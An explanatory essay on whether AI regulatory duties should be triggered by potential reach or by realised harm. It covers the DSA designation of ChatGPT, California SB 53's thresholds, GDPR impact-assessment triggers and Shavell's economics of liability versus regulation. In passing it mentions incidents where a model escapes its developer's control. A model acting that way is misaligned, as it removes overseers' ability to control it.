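# Potential reach versus realised harm as a trigger for AI regulatory obligations

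## Background: triggers, data protection duties and frontier models

A law that imposes safety duties on technology companies needs a test for who must comply. The test can be based on the harm a system could cause, judged by how large, capable or widely used it is, or on harm that has already occurred. Companies that make AI chatbots now face both kinds of test. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed OpenAI's ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. According to the Commission's notice *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT qualified because it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The designation did not require proof that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to minors,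 elections and users' mental well-being, among other things.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most heavily trained AI models, instead bases a reporting duty on harm. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a developer that loses control of such a model, causing death or bodily injury, must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither deadline depends on how many people use the model. However, injury alone does not trigger the duty to report. The duty applies only to developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and harm to someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice would probably not count as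 a reportable incident.

A duty's trigger is the fact that makes it apply to someone. The DSA's trigger is potential reach, meaning how many people a system could affect, so its duties apply ex ante, before anyone has shown harm. The trigger for the Californian reporting duty is realised harm, so that duty applies ex post.

### The parts of a trigger

Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. (California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier and stricter AI bill, SB 1047.) Besides the quantity and the value, a working law has to settle who does the measuring, what follows when someone crosses the threshold, and how the threshold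 can change. The DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, has rules on all of these.

The quantity is the average number of people in the EU who actively use a service each month, but this still leaves a choice about which parts of the service to count. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, covering only ChatGPT's search feature. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) pointed out, when the figure was 159.1 million, that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users. The choice made no difference for ChatGPT, since the search feature alone has four times as many users as the law requires, but it could determine whether a service near the threshold is covered.

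The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. A service does not suddenly become more dangerous when it reaches that number. As Bommasani and colleagues note, most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, and thresholds also favour what people can measure over what they are worried about. A measurable quantity used in place of the risk itself is called a proxy.

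Providers must count their own users and publish the figures every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, which brings it under the stricter rules. It can rely on the company's figures or any other information it has, and it can designate a service even if the company fails to report. If the Commission uses outside information, the company gets 10 working days to respond. SB 53 has no designation step for its main duties, so developers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "widespread null compliance" where the regulated company alone decides whether it is in scope, and cite earlier experience with AI rules in New York.

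Designation under the DSA brings duties that start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The provider must assess the systemic risks of its service by then, every year after that, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must also take measures against the risks it finds. Vermeulen and Lemoine also list independent audits, data access and transparency reporting. Heavier duties require a more accurate threshold, because companies will dispute the measurement if crossing it means a year of audits, whereas a crude proxy is enough if it only means filling in a form.

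When the EU's population has changed by at least 5%, the Commission must reset the user threshold to 10% of the population. This adjustment needs no new law, but it cannot replace user numbers with a better measure. A service leaves the tier after an uninterrupted year below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, and the Legislature must adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes. That process could produce a better measure, but only as quickly as the Legislature acts.

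Realised-harm triggers have the same parts, though they are easier to overlook. What is measured is an event, and the threshold is a level of severity, such as bodily injury. The company is usually the first to know about the event and has an obvious reason to classify it as less severe.

### The GDPR's institutions and duties

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It governs the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything an organisation can do with information about identifiable people, including collecting, storing, analysing and passing it on. Most of its duties fall on the controller. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree common positions, defines the controller in *Data controller or data processor* as whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. Its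 examples are businesses, small and medium-sized firms, public authorities and agencies. Staff who handle data at work act on the controller's behalf and are not controllers themselves. An outside firm that handles data for a controller, such as a payroll company, is a processor and has fewer duties.

Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority to enforce the regulation. An authority can demand information, enter premises, issue warnings and reprimands, order a controller to change how it processes data, ban the processing, and impose fines. The maximum fine for failing to carry out a required impact assessment or appoint a required data protection officer is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for breaches of the regulation's basic principles.

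A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written risk assessment that a controller must complete before it starts processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It describes the planned processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to address them. legalguide.ie's *High Risk Holders*, an Irish summary of the rule, adds that one assessment can cover a set of similar operations and that the controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer if it has one. If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high without further measures, the controller must consult the authority before going ahead.

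The data protection officer (DPO) is an adviser inside or outside the organisation who monitors its compliance and acts as the authority's contact. Public bodies must generally have one, and so must organisations whose core business involves certain kinds of large-scale processing. The officer takes no instructions on how to do the job and reports to the highest level of management. According to GDPR-Text's copy of the *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)*, which the EDPB's predecessor wrote, the controller or processor, rather than the officer personally, is responsible for a breach of the regulation.

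The DPIA and the DPO both have ex ante triggers, but the GDPR also has an ex post trigger. After a personal data breach, such as a leak or theft, the controller must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must also tell the affected people if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The regulation therefore attaches planning duties to expected risk and notification duties to events.

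### Frontier models and the laws that cover them

The AI laws discussed here apply to models that can do many different things. SB 53 calls them "foundation models" and defines them as trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU's AI Act calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model". Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which other companies use to build their own products.

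Training such a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the most common type of language model there is a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which is a large part of its appeal to lawmakers. SB 53 also counts the compute for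 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The figure is a total number of operations, not a computer's speed in operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses the two when it explains the unit.

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. SB 53 defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two definitions cover different models. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and only one of them, xAI's Grok 3, was among those eight. Epoch's figures are estimates, and developers often keep the true ones secret, but estimation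 error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The duties vary less than the definitions. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and found the same four duties in each: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing them. In a safety framework, a company sets out how it will recognise dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. SB 53 requires one only from "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must review it at least once a year and publicly justify any material change. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

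Testing is more contested. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, its top category, to evaluate those models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Illinois has approved a bill that requires evaluation by outsiders, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part.

### How the California report groups thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues group possible thresholds for frontier models by whether they measure properties of the developer, the cost, the model or its impact. They pair each with an existing law from another field.

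| Group | Example for AI | Existing law | When the fact is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules exempt firms with at most 10 employees from some injury records | At any time |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing the model | US clean air rules require permits for plants that emit, or could emit, 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
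| Model-level | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The DSA's 45 million monthly users | After deployment |

Their default advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue, and one aimed at misuse of a dangerous capability can use test results. Three practical considerations complicate this: how early it becomes known whether a developer meets the threshold, how hard that is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing limits what a law can usefully require. For example, there is little point in regulating how a developer handles its training data if it learns only after release that the law applies. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider close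 equivalents of all three, among other factors, when it recommends new definitions.

The Legislature followed the report less closely in SB 53's definitions. Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic developer-level thresholds, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. They also advised against using training compute alone, which they saw as at best an easy first filter. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, and the Legislature concedes in the opening findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

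This scheme has no group for realised harm. The impact group comes closest, but a count of users measures reach, and a product with a hundred million users can have a good safety record. The report covers harm in a separate chapter on adverse event reporting, whose main aim is to let regulators learn about dangers they had not thought to specify.

### Data protection as a precedent

The GDPR's drafters faced a problem much like the one AI lawmakers face today. They wanted organisations to assess risks in writing before anything went wrong, but only where their activities warranted it. They chose forward-looking triggers, defined them mostly without numbers, and left national authorities to specify what they meant. Those authorities have been doing so since 2018, so data protection has a record of how such definitions work in practice for regulators and companies, which frontier AI law mostly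 lacks.

The comparison is weakest on the number of organisations involved. A bakery with a customer mailing list is a controller, and so is Meta. Only a handful of firms develop frontier models, and in May 2026 Epoch AI counted only about eighteen models above even the EU's lower compute threshold. A data protection authority cannot examine every controller, so small organisations must be able to apply the test without a lawyer, and over-inclusion (catching harmless cases) burdens many of them. An AI regulator could write to every frontier developer by name. Over-inclusion would mean extra paperwork for a few companies, most of them rich, while under-inclusion (failing to catch dangerous cases) could leave out a large part of the risk even if it missed only one developer. Vague wording that confuses small controllers might therefore do little damage in frontier law. The difference would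 shrink if AI laws reached the many companies that modify other developers' models.

Data protection law and SB 53 also address different harms. In data protection, the number of people whose data an organisation holds is a fair guide to how many could suffer if it misuses or loses that data. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a material and foreseeable danger that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. One of those kinds is expert-level help with a biological weapon, which needs only one user. A model can pose such a risk even before it has any outside users, so the law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

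## When law should act on possible harm and when it can wait for actual harm

Economists have compared the two triggers since at least the 1970s, mostly with fires, pollution and road accidents in mind. They usually compare safety regulation, which requires precautions in advance, with liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused. Liability is the best-known response to actual harm, but an inspection or a fine after an accident gives companies much the same incentive.

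### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives the standard account of when law should regulate a risk in advance and when it should rely on liability after harm occurs. The choice depends on four factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, whether that party might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

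Knowledge, ability to pay and escape from suit all enter the mathematical model in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). Each party spends an amount $x$ on care. More care lowers $P(x)$, the probability of an accident, and $h$ is the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

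$$x + P(x)\,h$$

A party that faces only liability minimises its own expected cost instead:

$$x + P(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that someone sues after harm, and $y$ is the party's assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the party can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the party takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. For example, if a company with $1 million in assets could cause $10 million of harm and expects to be sued half the time, it will take only as much care as if the harm were $500,000.

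Regulation avoids this weakness, because in the model a party must meet the required standard of care before it may operate. But the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, not how much harm any particular party could do, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a party of average risk, so safer parties take too much care and more dangerous ones too little.

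Shavell gives a numerical example in which parties would cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires spending $86.12 on care. Whether liability does better than regulation depends on how much the parties own and how likely a lawsuit is.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool on its own | Best required spending if both tools apply |
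|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When regulation and liability are used together, the regulator can usually require less care, because the more dangerous parties already take extra care to avoid paying damages. When parties have $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the minimum standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. When they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance, the threat of liability is so weak that the regulator must set the standard as if liability did not exist. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) asked whether the two tools are substitutes or complements in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. In Shavell's model they are generally complements.

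Shavell also considers a regulator that knows more than the parties about the danger. If the parties underestimate the risk, they take too little care even when they would have to pay for all the harm they cause, so the regulator should raise the minimum level of care it requires. If they overestimate the risk, liability alone may make them careful enough.

In every version of the model, somebody knows the risk, but this may not be true of a new frontier AI system. Its developer has test results that no regulator has, and a government may know more about matters such as who is trying to build biological weapons, but neither can be sure what the system will do once millions of people use it. A fixed safety standard is then hard to write, and a duty to investigate makes more sense. The risk assessments that frontier AI laws require are largely duties of this kind.

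### Why checking after harm is cheaper

Waiting for harm generally costs less to administer. One way to wait is a negligence rule, under which people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains why this costs less with the example of restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so the system saves $3,000 in expected harm and is worth installing. Finding out whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

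If an inspector visits every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. If a court investigates only after a fire, restaurants still install sprinklers, because going without would mean a 4% chance of paying $100,000. With sprinklers, only 1% of restaurants have a fire, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow the gap. With a fine of $100,000, inspecting 2% of restaurants is enough to make them comply, at an average cost of $10, which is still twice as much. Investigating only after fires costs less because a restaurant that skips sprinklers raises its chance of being investigated from 1% to 4%, while its chance of a random inspection stays the same.

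Shavell infers that courts can examine conduct in more detail than regulators can. A fire code lists fixed precautions, but a court can also consider whether someone hung paper decorations too close to a halogen lamp. He therefore argues that a company that has met every regulatory requirement should still be open to a negligence claim.

How much money waiting saves depends on how many unnecessary checks the authorities avoid. The saving could be very large in data protection, but it is small for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Of the four determinants, this one gives the weakest reason to wait for frontier models to cause harm before regulating them.

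### Inputs and outputs, rules and standards

In a 1977 paper that Shavell cites, Donald Wittman framed the choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A driver's speed is an input to a road accident, and the collision is the output. Training compute is also an input. A regulator can ask about it before a model exists, but using a large amount of it does no damage in itself. Outputs such as injuries and thefts are the harms the law is meant to prevent, but a regulator can count them only after they have happened, and must still work out who was responsible.

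Louis Kaplow, another economist of law, distinguishes laws by when someone decides what they require (*Rules Versus Standards*, 1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, for instance by judging whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate matter, so either kind can be simple or complicated.

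Whether a duty is a rule or a standard is a separate question from whether it applies before or after harm. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any harm occurs, but only for processing "likely to result in a high risk", a standard that an authority may not interpret until it investigates years later. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is a rule, although it applies after harm.

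Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to gather the information in advance, but less work to apply, because a standard has to be interpreted by each company and again by an authority in each case. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. By this reasoning, the GDPR should have set precise rules for its many controllers, and AI law should have set standards for the few frontier developers. Instead, the controllers mostly got standards and the developers got a precise compute threshold. There is still a reasonable case for the threshold, because developers who judge for themselves whether a law covers them have less room to interpret a number conveniently than a phrase such as "high risk".

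### When an early duty is worth its cost

Suppose that a trigger flags a group of services and that everyone in the group must then take a precaution. The duty is worth imposing if

$$p \times H \times a > c$$

where $p$ is the share of flagged services that would otherwise cause harm, $H$ is the harm each of those would do, $a$ is the fraction of it that the duty averts, and $c$ is the cost of compliance per service. The condition is close to a test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, and which Shavell quotes: a defendant is liable if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its size. Hand's test applies to one defendant after an accident. Here $p$ is an average over everyone whom the trigger catches, so it depends on how good the trigger is.

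In a purely illustrative example, 20 of 1,000 services are dangerous. Each dangerous service would do 50 units of harm, compliance costs each service 1 unit, and the duty averts all the harm ($a = 1$). Applying the duty to every service would cost 1,000 units and avert 1,000 units of harm, so it would only break even.

Now suppose that a proxy, such as the number of users, flags 100 services, and that 15 of these are dangerous. The expected harm averted per flagged service is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, far above the cost of 1. In total, the duty costs 100 and averts 750. The other 900 services include only 5 dangerous ones. Extending the duty to them would cost 900 and avert 250, or about 0.28 per service, so it is better to rely on liability for these services.

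How well liability works for the five dangerous services depends on what their operators know. An operator that knows its service is dangerous will spend 1 to avoid a bill of 50, even if the chance of having to pay is only 3%. An operator that cannot tell whether its service is one of the five expects to pay about 0.28 in damages, so it will do nothing. Its victims may get compensation, but liability will not have prevented the harm.

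The results change if the proxy or the harm is different:

| Change to the example | Harm averted per flagged service | Harm averted per other service | Who should have the duty, if it costs 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 0.28 | Flagged services |
| The proxy flags 500 services to catch the same 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Flagged services |
| The proxy flags 100 but catches only 5 dangerous ones | 2.5 | 0.83 | Flagged services |
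| The proxy is no better than chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nobody gains; it breaks even |
| Harm is ten times as large | 75 | 2.8 | Everyone |
| Later action could undo 90% of the harm | 0.75 | 0.03 | Nobody |

A mediocre proxy can easily pass this test. If it covers only 5 of the 20 dangerous services, the duty still prevents harm worth two and a half times its cost, although three quarters of the harm comes from services it does not cover. Meeting the condition can therefore justify a duty, but it does not show that the trigger identifies dangerous services well.

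The most important factor is whether the harm can be reversed. If a regulator can later undo 90% of the damage, the early duty prevents only the remaining 10%, which is too little to justify imposing it even on the flagged group. Later action has its own costs, which slightly strengthen the case for the early duty. A court can order compensation for permanent damage but can't undo it. Some permanent harms are also much larger because they last longer, and in this example any harm above 180 units per dangerous service would justify applying the duty to everyone.

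The fraction $a$ should include only the additional harm that the duty prevents, so it should also exclude harm that liability would prevent anyway. If the prospect of being sued has already made the 15 flagged services safe, a legal duty to take the same precaution prevents no further harm, but the 85 harmless services still pay to comply.

Nobody has reliable values for $p$ or $H$ for frontier AI, but it can still help to calculate how large $p$ would have to be for the condition to hold. Suppose an assessment costs a developer $5 million and would avert half the harm from a $1 billion catastrophe, roughly the property-damage threshold in SB 53's definition. The duty is worth its cost if more than 1% of the models it covers would otherwise cause such a catastrophe. At $500,000 per assessment, the figure falls to 0.1%. People who disagree about the danger may still agree on a cheap duty,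 and many of their disagreements over an expensive one are about whether $p$ is above or below the break-even figure.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that the evidence is better after an accident, when investigators can establish what went wrong and how much damage it did. Regulators who act beforehand have to estimate both. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) notes that a tax on a risky activity requires the state to work out the expected harm, whereas liability only requires injurers to pay for harm that occurs. According to Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, this informational advantage is the main reason earlier writers mostly preferred to act afterwards, although Galle does not share their preference.

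Waiting for actual harm also avoids burdening companies that would not have caused any. In the worked example, 85 of the 100 flagged companies pay for a precaution they did not need, even though the proxy is a good one. A company that is responsible only for results can also choose the cheapest way to avoid harm, which may be one no regulator has thought of.

Both arguments need qualifying. The evidence improves only if somebody records what happened. If a developer keeps no logs of its model's actions, an investigator may learn very little after an incident, so even a law that waits for harm may need some earlier duties, such as keeping records. The first case is also informative only if similar cases are likely to follow. Road accidents are common enough that lessons from one can help prevent others, but regulators learn slowly from a type of disaster that happens once in a generation.

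Liability for actual harm can also burden companies that cause none. Courts make mistakes, and a company that cannot predict how a judge will view its conduct may buy expensive insurance or drop a useful product. A clear requirement set in advance can burden the company less if meeting it gives some protection in court. This conflicts with Shavell's view that compliance should give no immunity. Which position is better depends on whether unpredictable judgments or missed precautions do more damage.

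### Objections to waiting, and how far the replies go

Some harms are so widely spread that no victim has enough at stake to sue. Shavell gives this as one reason why the threat of a lawsuit can be weak, particularly for environmental and health risks. An AI service that cost each of ten million people one euro would cause this kind of harm. This objection to waiting for actual harm is easier to answer than the others, because the choice between public and private enforcement is separate from the choice of when to act. A regulator can act after the harm on behalf of everyone, and its fine need not depend on what any one person lost.

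Harm that nobody can trace to its source is harder to deal with. Suppose a town normally has 100 cases of an illness a year and a factory's emissions raise this to 130. Each patient has a 23% chance (30/130) of having fallen ill because of the factory. If a court requires proof that the factory was more likely than not the cause, every patient loses and the factory pays nothing for the 30 extra illnesses. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) surveys the case for proportional liability, under which the factory would pay each of the 130 patients 23% of their losses, so that its total payment roughly matched the harm it caused.

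Proportional liability works only if someone can estimate the increase in risk. That is possible for an illness with years of statistics, but much harder for the effect of chatbots on users' mental health, for example, because the products change every few months and so many people use them that a comparison group is hard to find. Tracing the harm can also be a problem. When an anonymous criminal uses an AI model to commit fraud, investigators may never learn which model it was. A duty that applies before harm occurs does not depend on finding the culprit, which is a strong argument for such a duty where misuse is the main concern.

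Liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell imagines a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets. Without sprinklers it expects to lose 4% of $10,000, or $400. Sprinklers cost much more than that, so it does not install them. An inspector who could fine it the same $10,000 could still make it comply by visiting often enough.

The usual reply is to make companies buy liability insurance, which *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a response to Galle, discusses at length. An insurer with enough capital to pay the claims has good reason to check its customers' precautions and charge careless customers more. But the insurer then has to judge the risk in advance, with the same shortage of evidence that made waiting attractive, and its premium is a guess if nobody has seen the type of accident before. Compulsory insurance is also an ex ante duty,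 so lawmakers need a trigger to decide who must buy it.

A company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold might be unable to pay for even a $1 billion catastrophe, although revenue is only a rough guide to assets. The smaller developers that the law exempts from its main duties would generally be even less able to pay. Liability deters the smallest companies least, so if ability to pay were the only consideration, they would need those duties most. The exemption makes more sense if small companies rarely train the most dangerous models or if compliance would cost them far more relative to their income.

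The most serious objection to waiting is that some harm is irreversible, since neither insurance nor a public enforcer can bring back the dead. Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that delaying a product may also do irreversible harm. If a duty holds up a medical product for a year, some patients it would have helped will die in the meantime, and these losses belong in $c$. They can also propose acting on near misses, such as a model that gets out of its developer's control but does no damage, which would give regulators some evidence before the worst happens. This works only if milder incidents come before the disaster, companies report them, and regulators then have enough time to act.

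## How European data protection law defines large-scale and high-risk processing

The case for acting early assumes that a law can identify dangerous activities before they do harm. The GDPR tries to do this with two phrases, "high risk" and "large scale". High risk determines who must write an impact assessment. Large scale is one sign of high risk and also helps determine who must appoint a data protection officer. The regulation defines neither phrase, so most of their practical meaning comes from guidelines that the national authorities wrote shortly before the regulation began to apply.

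### The wording of Articles 35 and 37

Article 35(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires an assessment before any type of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the article mentions new technologies in particular. The test applies to each type of processing rather than to a company as a whole, so a supermarket chain may need an assessment for the cameras in its shops but not for its payroll.

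The *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor until 2018, define a risk as an event and its consequences, estimated by severity and likelihood. The rights at stake include privacy, freedom of speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination. UK law uses the same wording, and *When do we need to do a DPIA?* from the ICO, the British regulator, similarly tells controllers to consider both likelihood and severity, and counts physical, material and non-material harm. Neither document explains how to combine likelihood and severity, so a small chance of ruining one person's career and a large chance of mildly embarrassing a thousand people could each be a high risk, depending on who makes the judgment.

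Article 35(3) names three cases in which an assessment is always necessary:

- a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale processing of data on criminal convictions or of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

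Two of the three cases depend on large scale, and the first depends on the equally vague word "extensive". The list begins with the words "in particular", so other processing can also be high-risk, and each national authority must publish a list of further types that need an assessment.

Article 37 uses "large scale" in setting out which organisations must appoint a data protection officer. Public bodies must appoint one whatever data they hold, except for courts acting in their judicial capacity. Any other organisation must appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of special categories of data or criminal records. The Working Party's guidelines on data protection officers give a hospital as an example of "core activities". Keeping patient records is a core activity because the hospital cannot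 provide health care safely without them. Paying staff is a support function, however many staff the hospital has.

Whether processing is large-scale matters more for appointing a data protection officer than for carrying out an impact assessment. A private organisation that does no large-scale processing never needs an officer under Article 37, although national law can require one. It may still need an assessment, because small-scale processing can be high-risk for other reasons.

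The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission has proposed, would require controllers to notify the authority only of data breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72, according to the legal news site Lexgo. The GDPR part of the package was still before the Council in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

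### Recital 91 and the four factors for large scale

Recital 91 comes closest to defining "large scale" in the GDPR. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help readers interpret it but do not create duties. Recital 91 describes large-scale operations as those that are meant to handle "a considerable amount of personal data" across a region, a country or several countries, and that could affect many people. The word "could" makes this a test of potential reach. The recital excludes the processing of patients' or clients' data by an individual doctor, other health professional or lawyer, and says a data protection impact assessment should not be mandatory in such cases.

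The Working Party conceded that a "large grey zone" lies between these extremes. It considered it impossible to give a precise number of people or amount of data that would suit every situation, and recommended that controllers consider four factors:

- how many people the data is about, counted in absolute terms or as a share of the relevant population;
- the volume of data, the range of different data items, or both;
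- how long the processing lasts, or whether it is permanent;
- the geographical area it covers.

The Working Party's examples of large-scale processing include a hospital's patient records, travel data from a city's transport cards, customer data at a bank or insurer, and a search engine's use of personal data for targeted advertising. Its only examples of processing that is not large-scale involve a doctor or lawyer working alone. These are all clear cases, so they do not help a clinic with four doctors or a regional chain of gyms decide whether their processing is large-scale. The Working Party expected that standard practice might in time produce more specific figures for common types of processing, and it planned to publicise examples of thresholds itself.

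The factors have no weights, and they can support opposite conclusions. A doctor's records may cover a wide range of data over forty years, but only a few people in a small area. The first factor, the number or proportion of people affected, can also conflict with itself. If a school collects data on all 25 pupils in one class, the number is small, but those pupils are 100% of the class, perhaps 5% of the school and almost 0% of the country's population. The guidelines do not define which of these groups is the relevant population.

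Even official bodies have disagreed about what counts as large-scale processing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation, gave an institution's internal phone directory as an example of processing that is not large-scale. The EDPB replied that it could not see why, since such a directory may contain many people's data and the proportion of the relevant population also counts. It recommended a different example.

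A note by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an institution that asked whether a particular number of people would make its processing large-scale. The institution planned to assess job applicants' skills and check whether they had ever faced disciplinary proceedings. The EDPS gave no number that the institution could apply to later projects. It concluded that, for this project, the share of the relevant population and the nature of the data together favoured a data protection impact assessment.

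### The nine criteria for high risk

For high risk in general, the Working Party drew up nine criteria. Its guidelines, known by their reference number WP248, ask the controller to check which of them the planned processing meets:

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction. One example is a company that builds marketing profiles from people's behaviour on its website.
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for instance decisions that could exclude people or discriminate against them.
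3. Systematic monitoring, which is a particular concern where people may not know who is collecting their data or cannot avoid it.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data. Besides the special categories and criminal records, this covers private communications, location, financial data and personal documents such as diaries.
5. Processing on a large scale, judged by the four factors.
6. Matching or combining datasets in a way that people would not reasonably expect.
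7. Data on vulnerable people, meaning those who cannot easily refuse because the controller has much more power than they do. Children, employees, patients and asylum seekers are examples.
8. Innovative use of technology, such as combining fingerprints and face recognition to control entry to a building.
9. Processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract, as when a bank checks a credit database before offering a loan.

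A controller can usually conclude that processing requires an assessment if it meets two criteria, though sometimes one is enough. The more criteria the processing meets, the more likely it is to be high-risk, whatever safeguards the controller plans. Safeguards belong in the assessment, so a controller cannot skip it by promising good security.

The two-criteria rule is easy to apply, but it gives every criterion the same weight, and several of them overlap. Patients are vulnerable by definition and their medical records are sensitive, so any processing of patient records meets two criteria. A credit check can count as scoring, as a barrier to a contract and, if nobody reviews the result, as an automated decision. A high count can therefore reflect the same risk counted several times.

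The Article 29 Working Party revised both its criteria for high-risk processing and its reading of "large-scale" within six months. In the April 2017 version of its guidelines on data protection impact assessments, it listed ten criteria, including transfers of data outside the EU, and wrote that processing which meets at least two "will require" an assessment. By October it had dropped the transfer criterion and softened the rule to "in most cases". Both versions discuss an online magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers. In April the Working Party judged that this met none of the criteria, but in October it counted the mailing as large-scale. It also added the large-scale criterion to its example of a hospital's patient records. The hospital still needed an assessment after these changes, and the magazine still did not.

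The October version also added the lone doctor to its table of examples. It lists two criteria for the doctor, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but concludes that an assessment is unlikely to be necessary. The rule is therefore a presumption that a controller can depart from in either direction. A controller that decides processing is not high-risk even though it matches the criteria must document its reasons and record the views of its data protection officer.

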